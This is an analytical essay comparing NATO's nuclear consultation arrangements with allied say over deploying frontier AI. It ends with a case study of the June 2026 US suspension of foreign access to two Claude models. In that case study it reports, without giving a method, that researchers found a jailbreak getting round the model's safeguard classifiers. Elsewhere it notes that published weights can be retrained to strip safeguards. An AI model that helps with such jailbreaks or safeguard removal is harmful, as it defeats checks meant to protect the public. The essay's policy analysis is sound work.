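# Disanalogies between nuclear use decisions and governing deployment of a powerful AI system

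## How allies are consulted on nuclear use, and what deploying an AI system means

The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) is a military alliance of 32 countries, three of which (the United States, the United Kingdom and France) have nuclear weapons. Since the 1950s, the other members have sought a say in when and how the United States would use its nuclear weapons on their behalf, and the alliance has given them one through committees, guidelines, bilateral agreements and exercises. Consultation here means that a government hears its allies' views before it decides. It does not have to follow those views unless an agreement requires it to.

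Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) propose giving allies a similar say if the United States comes to control the most powerful AI, possibly including artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. The proposal relies on a similarity between using a nuclear weapon and deploying a powerful AI system, but the two also differ in obvious ways. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, while AI systems run all day. Private companies hold AI systems and sell access to them, thieves can copy them, and they act and improve fast. How much these differences matter depends on what say NATO's non-nuclear members have over nuclear use, which is less than a vote and in places hard to determine.

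### The parts of NATO's nuclear consultation

The senior committee is the Nuclear Planning Group, which the allies set up in December 1966. In the years before, they had argued over schemes for owning nuclear weapons together, none of which settled how such a force could act against an American veto. The archive collection NATO's *Nuclear Planning Group* (2017) traces the shift that followed, from plans for shared ownership to consultation on policy.

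Every NATO ally except France belongs to the Nuclear Planning Group, usually represented by its defence minister, and the Group decides by consensus. According to NATO's *Nuclear Planning Group (NPG)*, its work covers doctrine, planning, the placing of forces, exercises and the safety of the weapons. A staff group of national delegates prepares the meetings, and a High Level Group of policy officials from the capitals, chaired by an American, advises the ministers. Most of this is slow work on policy for years ahead. On 18 June 2026, for instance, the ministers agreed to keep modernising the alliance's nuclear capabilities and to strengthen its planning, according to NATO's statement (2026).

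The Group's role in a war is less clear. NATO now describes it as the forum for consultation and decision-making "in peacetime, crisis and conflict". In *No Annihilation Without Representation*, Michaels (2022) found from declassified records that the Group dealt only with peacetime policy during the Cold War. A wartime request to use nuclear weapons would have gone to the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's highest political body, or to the Defence Planning Committee, which took over such matters after France left the integrated military command in 1966.

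Ministers meeting in Athens in May 1962 pledged to consult on nuclear use in wartime, under guidelines that distinguished three cases. After a Soviet nuclear attack, the chances to consult would be "extremely limited". After a large conventional attack, the allies "anticipated" consultation. The guidelines made the decision subject to prior consultation in the Council only in the least urgent case, a smaller or more ambiguous aggression that conventional forces could not hold. The public communiqué, NATO (1962), mentioned "various circumstances" without listing them. The whole pledge applied only if time and circumstances permitted. A 1985 report to the US Senate's Foreign Relations Committee, which Michaels quotes, concluded that consultation was therefore not mandatory and that the chain of command could release weapons without it.

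A British government paper from 1983 described roughly how consultation would work, if it happened. A senior NATO commander would ask for the release of nuclear weapons, and the request would go to all member governments and to the Council. If time permitted, their views would go to Washington and London, which would decide and then inform everyone else. In December 1968 all the members except the United States, which had declined to take part in the exercise, agreed on principles that left the final decision to the nuclear power and did not aim at unanimity. Donald Rumsfeld told a NATO meeting in May 1974 that consultation was not meant to produce a collective view.

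West Germany asked in 1967 for a "special influence" for countries that host nuclear weapons. In 1968 NATO agreed to give "special weight" to the views of the allies most directly involved: the country on or from whose territory the weapon would be used, the country providing the warhead, and the country providing or manning the aircraft or missile. This did not give them a formal veto. In *A Nuclear Veto?* (2025), an analysis of the alliance's current procedures, Majnemer finds it unclear what the principle would mean in practice. One reason for doubt is that the United States supplies the warheads, so it qualifies for special weight whenever the use of one of its own weapons is at issue.

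The allies also rehearsed consultation. In a 1975 exercise called WINTEX, commanders sent warning messages and release requests, the Defence Planning Committee discussed them, and the Secretary General passed the committee's views to the nuclear powers, while a mock cabinet in London instructed the British ambassador. West Germany's ambassador complained that other countries had not sent people of comparable rank, and an American assessment of the 1977 exercise found that players tended to skip the weighty political decisions. Most of the ministers who would have had to use the procedure did not learn it, because stand-ins took their place. The current annual exercise, Steadfast Noon, rehearses the delivery of the weapons. *Nuclear weapons sharing, 2023* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 2022 round involved 14 countries and up to 60 aircraft.

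### Who can start a nuclear strike and who can stop one

Having "a say" in nuclear use can mean positive control, which is the power to ensure that a system is used, or negative control, which is the power to prevent its use after someone else has authorised it. Both differ from custody, which is physical or technical possession of the weapon.

The American bombs in Europe illustrate all three. Kristensen and colleagues estimated that the United States kept about 100 of them at six bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. A more recent count by the Federation of American Scientists gives 100 to 120, with the United Kingdom as a possible sixth host country. American units guard the bombs, which carry coded locks called permissive action links. The locks date from the early 1960s, after a congressional inquiry found that some allies could have launched weapons on alert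 aircraft by themselves, even though the weapons were nominally in American custody. Today an allied crew can deliver a bomb only if the United States authorises its use and hands it over. Majnemer therefore concludes that the United States alone has positive control.

The dispute is over negative control, which the allies formally have. A 2022 NATO factsheet states that a nuclear mission needs explicit political approval from the Nuclear Planning Group, as well as authorisation from the US president and the British prime minister. Since the Group works by consensus, this would give each of its members, now 31, a veto. Yet NATO also states that the United States keeps "absolute control and custody" of the bombs in Europe. If a president chose to act without the Group's approval, the outcome would depend on that custody and on what the allies could physically do.

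Allies that host no bombs could do little to block nuclear use. Several of them would support a nuclear mission with refuelling, reconnaissance or attacks on air defences, and they could withhold that support, but American forces could supply it themselves. A host can also ground its own aircraft, close its airspace, or obstruct American movements on its bases. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Belgian, Dutch, German and Italian crews would each carry the 10 to 15 bombs at one base in their country, while American aircraft would carry the 20 to 30 bombs at each of two bases, Aviano in Italy and Incirlik in Turkey. If all four countries refused to fly, this would directly affect only about half of the bombs.

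Even that half is not secure against Washington, which could decline to release the weapons to the host, fly its own aircraft in, or fly the bombs out. Turkey is an unusual case because it does not let the United States base the necessary aircraft permanently at Incirlik. They would have to arrive during the crisis, and the Turkish government could refuse them then. Majnemer leaves open whether any host would be willing or able to obstruct American forces in this way, and that seems hard to settle in peacetime.

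The United States brought cruise missiles to Europe in the 1980s. Crews could fire them from inside their bases but preferred to drive them out to firing areas first, which required the host country's cooperation. The Senate report of 1985 called this an "effective potential veto". This too suggests that an ally's practical power to refuse depends less on its seat in a committee than on whether the United States needs something from it at the time.

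### Three bilateral agreements

Some governments wanted more than consultation, and negotiated one to one with Washington for a joint decision, an agreement that use requires the consent of two or more governments. A joint decision enforced by hardware is usually called "dual key". Two people from two countries must each turn a key, or its electronic equivalent, before the weapon will work. Three sets of texts show how differently governments can write a promise of joint decision.

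The oldest and least detailed of these agreements is the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), which Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill approved while the atomic bomb was still in development. Neither country would use the weapon against third parties "without each other's consent". The clause applies anywhere in the world, makes no exception for emergencies and sets out no procedure for seeking consent. Britain gained this right as a partner pooling its scientists and resources with the Americans, and the same document let the US president set the terms for dividing post-war commercial advantages. In 1945 American officials told their British counterparts of the decision to bomb Japan, and the British did not object. Michaels considers it debatable whether an objection would have changed anything.

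Italy's agreement is narrower and more legalistic. It consists of two exchanges of notes dated 13 January 1962, preserved in the American Embassy, Rome's *Transmitting Documents Constituting Military Atomic Stockpile and "Consent" Agreements* (1962). Under the stockpile agreement, the United States keeps custody of the weapons and Italy provides the land and external security. The consent agreement covers only American weapons located in Italy and allows their use only if both governments agree. They would decide in light of the circumstances at the time and with regard to Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, the collective defence clause. The reference to Article 5 seems to encourage them to consent. American negotiators had first offered a vague reference to the procedures of NATO's supreme commander in Europe, but the Italians insisted on more and got it.

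In the Canadian case, the two governments would have had hardly any time to make a joint decision. Lester Pearson, then leader of the opposition, told Canadians in January 1963 that an American finger would be on the trigger and a Canadian finger on the safety catch. As prime minister later that year, he obtained a text to that effect, which called for consultation between the governments "where practical" and for use only "when authorized by both Governments". The New Zealand Press Association's *Canada's H-Bombs*, a report of August 1963, described the same arrangement, with the United States keeping custody of the weapons. But the weapons were meant to shoot down incoming Soviet bombers, and Canada's own military had objected that a two-key system suited offensive weapons better than ones that would be needed with the enemy overhead.

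A further exchange of notes in 1965 met the objection. It defined emergencies, such as a Soviet attack on North America or on another NATO member, in which the commander of the joint North American air defence could go ahead without Canadian authorisation. Canadian officials had already been willing in the early 1950s to waive consultation if the Soviet Union attacked the continent or an ally, but had strong reservations about waiving it for attacks on American forces elsewhere. Canada in effect consented in advance for named events and kept the right to refuse in all other cases.

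Very few of these promises were backed by physical controls. In Italy, only the Jupiter missiles, deployed there from 1960 to 1963, had a dual key, so the Italians had to trust the promise of consultation for the other weapons. In 1983, British ministers considered asking for a dual key over the American cruise missiles but accepted a joint decision on paper instead, partly because the request would have implied that Britain had lost confidence in the Americans.

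### Why more consent can mean less deterrence

Washington resisted anything firmer because a nuclear threat deters an adversary only if the adversary believes the owner might carry it out. Each additional government with a right to refuse makes that harder to believe. Majnemer calls this the credibility–consensus trade-off.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 30 other governments in the Nuclear Planning Group has a 95 per cent chance of agreeing to a given American strike, independently of the rest. The chance that all 30 agree is 0.95 to the power of 30, or about one in five. Governments consult and put pressure on each other, so the real chance would be higher than this calculation suggests. But 95 per cent may be too generous. Majnemer cites a survey in which majorities of German and Dutch respondents opposed nuclear use even in reply to a Russian nuclear strike, and notes that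 the countries now hosting American nuclear weapons are well behind the front line, where fear of escalation can outweigh fear of invasion.

In 1969, Canadian and British representatives suggested that the Council or the Defence Planning Committee might have a veto after the president had released the weapons. American officials responded with a further worry, that if use depended on one channel of consultation, an enemy could hope to paralyse the alliance by destroying that channel.

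Allies differed in how much say they wanted over nuclear use. They had good reason to want a veto, especially the host countries, which could become targets in retaliation for a strike they had opposed. But West Germany, where much of the fighting would have taken place, also saw that giving several governments a veto would make deterrence less credible, and that a late decision could mean wider destruction inside Germany. Michaels reports that the West German government therefore saw advantages in leaving the decision to the United States, while it kept pressing for a bilateral right to be heard. In the mid-1950s, some in the Danish government were reluctant to have any influence, because if the public learned of it, people would press them to use it to refuse.

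With interests this mixed, clear rules had drawbacks for nearly every member. In 1968 NATO's Secretary General, Manlio Brosio, used a questionnaire to ask the members who would make the ultimate decision, who could start a consultation, and whether the allies should try to reach a common judgement. The United States chose not to answer. Melvin Laird, the US defence secretary, told Brosio the following February that detailed procedures would threaten to paralyse the decision-maker and might tempt the Soviets to test the alliance. According to Michaels, the members deliberately left the matter open because settling it would have exposed their divisions, and they accepted the risk of chaos in a war to preserve cohesion in peacetime.

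Majnemer correctly observes that deterrence and cohesion both held despite the vagueness, but no NATO commander ever had to send a real release request, so the arrangement has never been tested in war. The closest it came to a test was in October 1962, five months after the Athens meeting, during the Cuban missile crisis, which Michaels lists as an important case in which consultation did not take place.

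### From training to deployment

A present-day AI model starts out as a very large mathematical function whose internal numbers, called weights, are close to random. In the first and longest phase of training, software shows the model enormous quantities of text and other data, measures the errors in its predictions, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce them. Later phases reward the model for giving useful answers, completing tasks and refusing certain requests. Anyone with the trained weights and enough computers can run the model, while an outsider without the weights must go through someone who has them. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time.

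The other ingredient is compute, the chips and data centres needed to train and run models. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Running a single copy takes far fewer, so once training is finished, a developer can use the same chips to run many copies at once. This already weakens the comparison with a bomb, which is a single object that can be used only once.

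Deployment means putting a trained model to use, and it takes several forms. One is internal deployment, in which the developer's own staff use the model, before or without any public release, to write software, run experiments or help build the next model. Engineers only have to connect the model to the company's tools. This usually happens out of public view, and outsiders may learn of it months later or never. A government that held a model could do the same on its own closed networks.

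Most people use AI in a second form, through a company's servers. A user types a request into an app, or a customer's software sends one through a programming interface, which lets one program call on another. The company's computers run the model and send back the result, and the weights stay where they are. Because every request passes through its machines, the company can screen and log what users ask, turn away particular customers or countries, and withdraw the model altogether. In nuclear terms, the company has custody and, day to day, both positive and negative control, subject to whatever its government can order by law. Custody is slightly less clear when the developer lets a cloud provider run the model in the provider's own data centres, since the weights then sit on another firm's machines under contract.

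In the third form, the developer publishes the model's weights, and anyone may download them, run them on their own hardware, and retrain them, including to remove the safeguards. The developer can stop offering the weights but cannot recall the copies, so nobody has negative control over all of them, a situation the custody rules for nuclear bombs exist to prevent.

Developing and deploying an AI model involves several decisions, none of which corresponds on its own to a president's release of a nuclear weapon. There are separate decisions to train the model, begin internal use, open it to customers, choose those customers, and possibly publish the weights, and different people may make them at different times. Anyone promising to consult allies "before deployment" would therefore have to specify which decision they mean. If the promise covered only public release, consultation could come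 after months of internal use. If it covered every use, consultation would be required for each request sent to the model.

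## The argument for consulting allies on AI as on nuclear weapons

The United States has about 75 per cent of global AI compute, according to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025). The US government also decides which allies may use the American models that are best at finding and exploiting security flaws, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* just before NATO met in Ankara in July. An Estonian think tank, the International Centre for Defence and Security, argues in *Europeanising NATO* (2026) that European allies need to be able to use AI in defence without the United States.

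So far this is the kind of dependence many allies already accept for fighter aircraft. The argument for nuclear-style consultation needs the stronger claim that the most capable AI could determine whether other states survive as independent powers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that destabilising advances in AI could rupture the balance of power. In a November 2025 essay for the Modern War Institute, Iskander Rehman considers the possibility that a country that alone possessed superintelligence (AI that surpasses people in every intellectual field) would overwhelm others as the Spanish conquerors overwhelmed the Aztecs.

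If that is right, America's allies are roughly where West Germany was in the 1960s, because their survival may depend on a capability that another state holds and will not give up control of. NATO has nevertheless given such allies some voice in nuclear policy for sixty years. According to NATO, its High Level Group was still calling nuclear consultation a cornerstone of the alliance's nuclear policy in May 2026. Allies who face the same problem with AI should therefore ask for the same kind of consultation.

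The United States might have its own reasons to agree to consult its allies on AI. An interviewee in ChinaTalk's *Will everyone get nukes* explains that the American nuclear umbrella also served American interests. It kept the economies of Western Europe and East Asia open to American trade, and allies who trusted it had less reason to build bombs themselves. AI may offer a similar bargain, because allies control things the United States needs. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points to British and Canadian researchers and to the Dutch company ASML and the Taiwanese company TSMC, on which the production of advanced chips depends. Allies shut out of an American project could pool these resources in one of their own. Belfield considers this a second-best option of doubtful credibility, since the East Asian allies rely on the United States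 for their defence against China, but thinks it still gives allies some leverage.

Allies may not keep this leverage. Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* warns that the United States, once it had superintelligence, could dominate without their help. Allies have less to bargain with the longer they wait, so the essay recommends that they press now for commitments such as transparency about how the AI systems inside the American government are meant to behave.

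Existing proposals tend to ask for more than consultation. Belfield proposes a partnership in which the United States, its allies and the leading companies would jointly fund and carry out the largest training runs. Belfield ranks such a project above both a private and a purely national one on five of seven desirable properties, including safety and legitimacy, but second on security and last on feasibility. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner foresaw a coalition of democracies modelled on the Quebec Agreement, according to the summary in *AGI as National Security*. Dubach notes in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that no such coalition had formed by May 2026. NATO turned to consultation after its schemes for joint ownership had failed, and Washington would presumably find it easier to consult allies on AI than to give them a share in the project.

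How much the allies' survival depends on AI is debatable. James Fearon, a contributor to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, thinks that even a state with huge AI-driven advantages could not safely invade a rival with nuclear weapons. Within NATO, this mainly reassures Britain and France, which have their own nuclear weapons. The other allies rely for nuclear protection on the United States, which also leads in AI, and this weakens the analogy somewhat. NATO's consultation was for allies who feared the Soviet Union, and who also feared that the Americans would fight a nuclear war on their territory or fail to fight one for them. It was not meant to protect them from domination by the United States, which is one of the concerns of Forethought's essay, and it would be worth less to allies who feared that.

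### Five premises

Suppose the survival claim holds. It gives allies a reason to want consultation over AI, but it does not show that consultation would work. For that, AI must also resemble nuclear weapons in the respects that made consultation workable. The transfer relies on five premises:

1. There is an identifiable decision to consult about.
2. A government makes that decision.
3. The parties' stake in it is security, not trade.
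4. The object exists in countable copies under custody, so a refusal binds.
5. There is time to consult.

A promise to consult allies before a decision makes sense only if the decision happens at an identifiable moment. For NATO, that moment came when a commander requested permission to use nuclear weapons. Ankit Panda, in an essay in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), suggests that AI may never have its "Hiroshima moment" and may instead improve and spread gradually, as electricity did.

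A government has to make the decision because alliances are between governments. In the United States only the president can order a nuclear launch, so a commitment that binds the president covers everyone authorized to give the order. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) compares this sole authority with the position of company heads such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose individual decisions to release a model could eventually harm millions of people. The comparison is fair as a warning about concentrated power, but it also points to a difficulty for consultation, because company heads, unlike governments, are not parties to alliance treaties such as the North Atlantic Treaty.

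No ally bought nuclear strikes from the United States or sold competing ones, so defence ministers discussing the use of a weapon could disagree about whose territory it would devastate without also wondering whose industry would profit. Trade always played some part in nuclear cooperation between allies, though, and the Quebec Agreement had a clause on it.

*The History, Law and Governance of NATO Nuclear Sharing* (Alberque, 2026) describes the pairing of American-held warheads with allied aircraft and missiles as a model of shared risk and responsibility. Because the United States had custody of the warheads, it could enforce a refusal to release one. The warhead stayed in its vault, and nobody else had a copy of it.

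Time was the weakest of the five even for nuclear weapons, which is why the Athens guidelines had an escape clause and Canada had exceptions for emergencies. So the case for consulting allies on AI requires enough time only on the occasions that matter to them, but those might be the occasions that leave the least time.

### What researchers take from the nuclear comparison

The general dispute over whether AI is like nuclear weapons is older and much larger than the question of consultation. The fullest survey, Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), covers 43 English-language works that draw on the nuclear domain to derive lessons for governing AI. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web, then added some items from reference lists. Hatz left out works that only discussed the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, and works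 that made no recommendations for AI.

Studies comparing AI with nuclear technology fall into four problem areas. The first is the early years of a transformative technology, especially the 1940s. The best-known case is the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body, which the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The second is strategy between rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, describe "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states deter one another from a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. The third is international institutions and agreements, including whether AI needs a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear facilities to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. The fourth is domestic safety regulation,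 where studies borrow from the rules for nuclear power stations.

Hatz also lists the differences that critics cite. AI is a general-purpose technology, whereas a nuclear weapon has a narrow use. AI is also digital and hard to detect, private firms do most of the research, people disagree about how dangerous it is, and it develops quickly and unpredictably. Hatz accepts all this but finds that the analogy can be useful even if the two technologies are not closely similar. It supplies concepts, such as deterrence, that help to describe AI competition even where the competition works differently. It also provides warnings, and the differences help here, because it is useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. Finally, it makes bold proposals easier to discuss, because statesmen once took equally bold ones seriously.

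This is a persuasive defence of studying nuclear history, but it supports the case for consultation less than it might seem to. Copying a working arrangement from one field to the other is what Hatz calls direct policy transfer, which Hatz acknowledges requires close similarity. If the five premises fail, NATO consultation cannot serve as a template for consulting allies on AI, though it can still be a source of vocabulary or warnings.

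Consultation among allies is also missing from the four areas. Hatz's example search terms include "arms control", "IAEA" and "nonproliferation", which might not have turned up a study of how NATO members talk to one another. The gap may therefore reflect the search as well as the literature.

### What the critics object to

The critics have a good case against the proposals they address. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) states it clearly. It argues that the nuclear regime is essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others cannot get without them. Plutonium and enriched uranium meet that condition. AI has no equivalent, since smugglers have moved large numbers of advanced chips into China, Chinese firms may in time learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the need for chips. The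 article adds that even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance, though it allows that superintelligence might change this.

Two earlier pieces reach similar conclusions by other routes. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, written for Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) stress that weapons material leaves measurable traces that let inspectors expose a secret programme, while software leaves no such traces. They also wrote that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI. The evidence for serious security risks, at least, has grown since then. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos found vulnerabilities in classified American systems within hours during a government test. In *AI and the A-bomb*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Klyman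 and Piliero (2024) observe that a country can run nuclear power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade, whereas the AI system that helps a chemist find a drug could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. They count 51 notable models built by firms in 2023 and two built by governments.

Nearly all of these objections concern attempts to stop AI from spreading, to inspect it, or to restrain a rival. Contributors to the volume by Kreps and colleagues broadly agree that traditional arms control suits AGI badly. Two of them, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, argue that this is because military and civilian AI are so entangled that inspecting one would mean exposing the secrets of both. This is a serious obstacle between the United States and China, but a smaller one between the United States and the Netherlands, because allies already share some secrets and nobody is asking the Dutch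 to verify that the United States has disarmed.

The critics often leave room for something like consultation. Klyman and Piliero suggest adapting the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, which requires advance notice of dangerous manoeuvres, to provide for notice of large training runs. The more than 60 specialists at a Federation of American Scientists roundtable in February 2026 doubted that anyone could build a full AI counterpart to the non-proliferation regime, but several speakers named exchanges among allies and partners as a plausible place to start.

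### When a difference matters

Some of the facts behind the objections still matter a great deal for allies, though for different reasons than the critics had in mind. It is sensible to treat a difference between AI and nuclear weapons as important only if the mechanism in question depends on the feature that differs.

AI has no input like plutonium, so an export cartel, which depends on controlling such an input, would not work. The United States can still brief allied ministers, since that only requires it to know something they do not. A veto can work while one country holds the only model of its kind, but it loses value as others build or obtain something comparable.

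The same test applies to similarities. Klyman and Piliero list ten similarities and ten differences between AI and nuclear weapons, but weighing one list against the other would be a mistaken way to settle the matter. Both technologies could cause a catastrophe, which explains why allies want a say but doesn't show that anyone could give them one in time.

Applying the test takes some care, because a mechanism can depend on a feature that nobody noticed while it was always there. Consultation, for example, depends on detection, because an ally needs to know whether a promise to consult has been kept. If the United States had used a nuclear weapon without asking its NATO allies, they would all have known within hours, but the internal deployment of a new AI model could escape their notice for much longer. The critics' point that AI leaves no physical traces is therefore relevant to consultation,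 even though NATO's members never needed instruments to find out about American bombs in Europe, since the Americans told them.

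## The June 2026 suspension of foreign access to two Claude models

In June 2026 the US government cut off its allies' access to two frontier models, and the allies found out immediately because the models stopped working for them. The government had never before explicitly limited the release of a frontier model, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

### From release to restoration

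The background to the suspension was an earlier model called Mythos, which Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, had announced in April. Mythos could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks. Anthropic kept it from the general public and gave it to selected organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. According to Herrera and Nolan, the 12 launch partners were all American, and so were the 40 or so software companies that followed. Foreign governments and businesses wanted access too. The administration approved Anthropic's list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them abroad. Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more.

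On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners received it.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak for Fable, a way of wording requests that got round its safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on Thursday 11 June in a call with White House officials about another matter, and then told the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. On Friday the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. A source familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic had heard nothing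 before then to suggest that the government saw Fable's export as a security threat. The source also said that the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline.

The formal directive arrived at 5:21 that afternoon, Washington time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It required a government licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. The letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials had described the jailbreak to the company only verbally. Anthropic's two public statements do not mention the 90 minutes, and the later one describes the order as taking effect immediately. Depending on the account, the company had between zero and 90 minutes' notice. By ten that evening it had switched off both models for everyone,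 including Americans.

Americans also lost access because, as Anthropic later explained, it could not reliably verify users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have satisfied the order, which also covered foreigners living in the United States.

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent a second letter. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. According to the Semafor report quoted in Daring Fireball's *White House Grants Access to Anthropic’s Mythos Model to 100+ U.S. Institutions* (2026), more than 100 American institutions regained access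 this way, and the letter did not mention Fable.

Meanwhile Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by the company's count, blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refused more harmless requests. It also promised the US government earlier access to future models, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and compute for joint research. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and users around the world regained access to Fable the next day. Mythos 5 returned more slowly, first to a set of American organisations, while Anthropic was still working with the government on readmitting its foreign partners. The Commerce Department can withdraw access again whenever it sees fit, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*.

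### The legal grounds and the lawsuit

Lutnick's directive was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. The department can impose the requirement quickly because it doesn't have to invite public comment first.

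This one cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia, will use an item.

Lawyers called the letter novel partly because it treated the use of a model over the internet as an export. Fable's users never receive its weights. Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it.

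The government could reply that access gives away more than it seems to, because a rival can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this reply weak. The rule on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exempts finished programs, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from them to the source code. If the chance of laborious extraction does not bring finished programs under the rule, it is difficult to see why it should bring a chatbot's answers under it.

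The geographical reach was new as well. The military-intelligence rule applies to a defined set of countries, but the letter covered every foreign national. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for a worldwide requirement based on that concern. For allies, this is the strongest legal objection, because the letter cited a risk from adversaries but applied the licence requirement to Britain and Canada too.

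In a letter to Lutnick dated 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act sets out for identifying an emerging technology (Members of Congress, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

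Lawfare found the order's legal framework at least plausible on its face, unlike that behind the Pentagon's attempt earlier in the year to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over the terms of military use of its models.

Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable and has employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It asked the court to cancel the directive, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its legal powers. Legion dropped the case once Anthropic had restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. The court therefore did not rule on whether the government may issue such a directive again.

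### The government's security reasons

Kessler denied that the order was a reaction to Jassy's call and said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. This account has some support in Washington Post reporting, summarised by Herrera and Nolan, that the National Security Agency, which handles American electronic espionage, was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. The growth of the Glasswing list had also damaged officials' trust in Anthropic, because one of the added organisations was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that it quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked.

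Officials also explained why they had singled out Anthropic. One told Axios that other models on the market did not pose the same risk because none exceeded Mythos's level of capability (Fortune, 2026).

Anthropic's rebuttal focused on the jailbreak. In its tests, several less capable models found the same software flaws that Fable had found for Amazon's researchers, and every model it tried could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. If those tests are right, this jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing they couldn't get from other models. The tests do less to address the government's broader worry, because Fable contained the same model as Mythos 5, and only the safeguards kept the public from using its full abilities. Anthropic thought it likely that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Officials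 who accepted that assessment had reason to act before it happened.

The administration also seemed to want the problem fixed. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote within days that the hope was for Anthropic to fix it and for Fable to return to general release as soon as possible, according to InfoQ (2026). The controls were lifted after Anthropic strengthened the safeguards.

The security case does not explain well why the rule divided users by nationality. As written, it would have left an American criminal free to use Fable and locked out a Dutch hospital's security team. More than 170 technology executives complained in an open letter, reported by DW, that the curbs took the strongest tools away from the people defending computer systems. The public evidence does not settle whether the motive was hostility to Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Dean Ball, who had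 briefly served in the administration, could not tell which it was, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

### What allied governments knew and did

Washington does not appear to have consulted or warned any ally before the order. The Next Web (2026) reported that European governments, companies and research institutions with Glasswing access lost it without notice, and counted NATO among those cut off. It also named the EU's cybersecurity agency, though accounts differ on how close the EU had come to getting access. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes an offer of access in early June, after weeks of negotiation, which the order cancelled days later. Canada's cyber defence agency had already been using Anthropic's most advanced model as a trusted partner, according to Michael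 Geist (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but nothing suggests that Washington contacted London before issuing the order.

The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary applications for export licences, but Kessler testified that an is-informed letter, the instrument used for the suspension, does not need their formal sign-off. State and Defense, the two departments that deal most with allies, therefore had no formal part in a decision that affected all of those allies.

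Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend lobbying the White House to exempt Britain from the ban, but a source close to President Trump told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of an exemption (The Next Web, *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*). Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, treated the ban as a defence matter, noting that militaries now use the most capable models in drones and in systems that shoot drones down.

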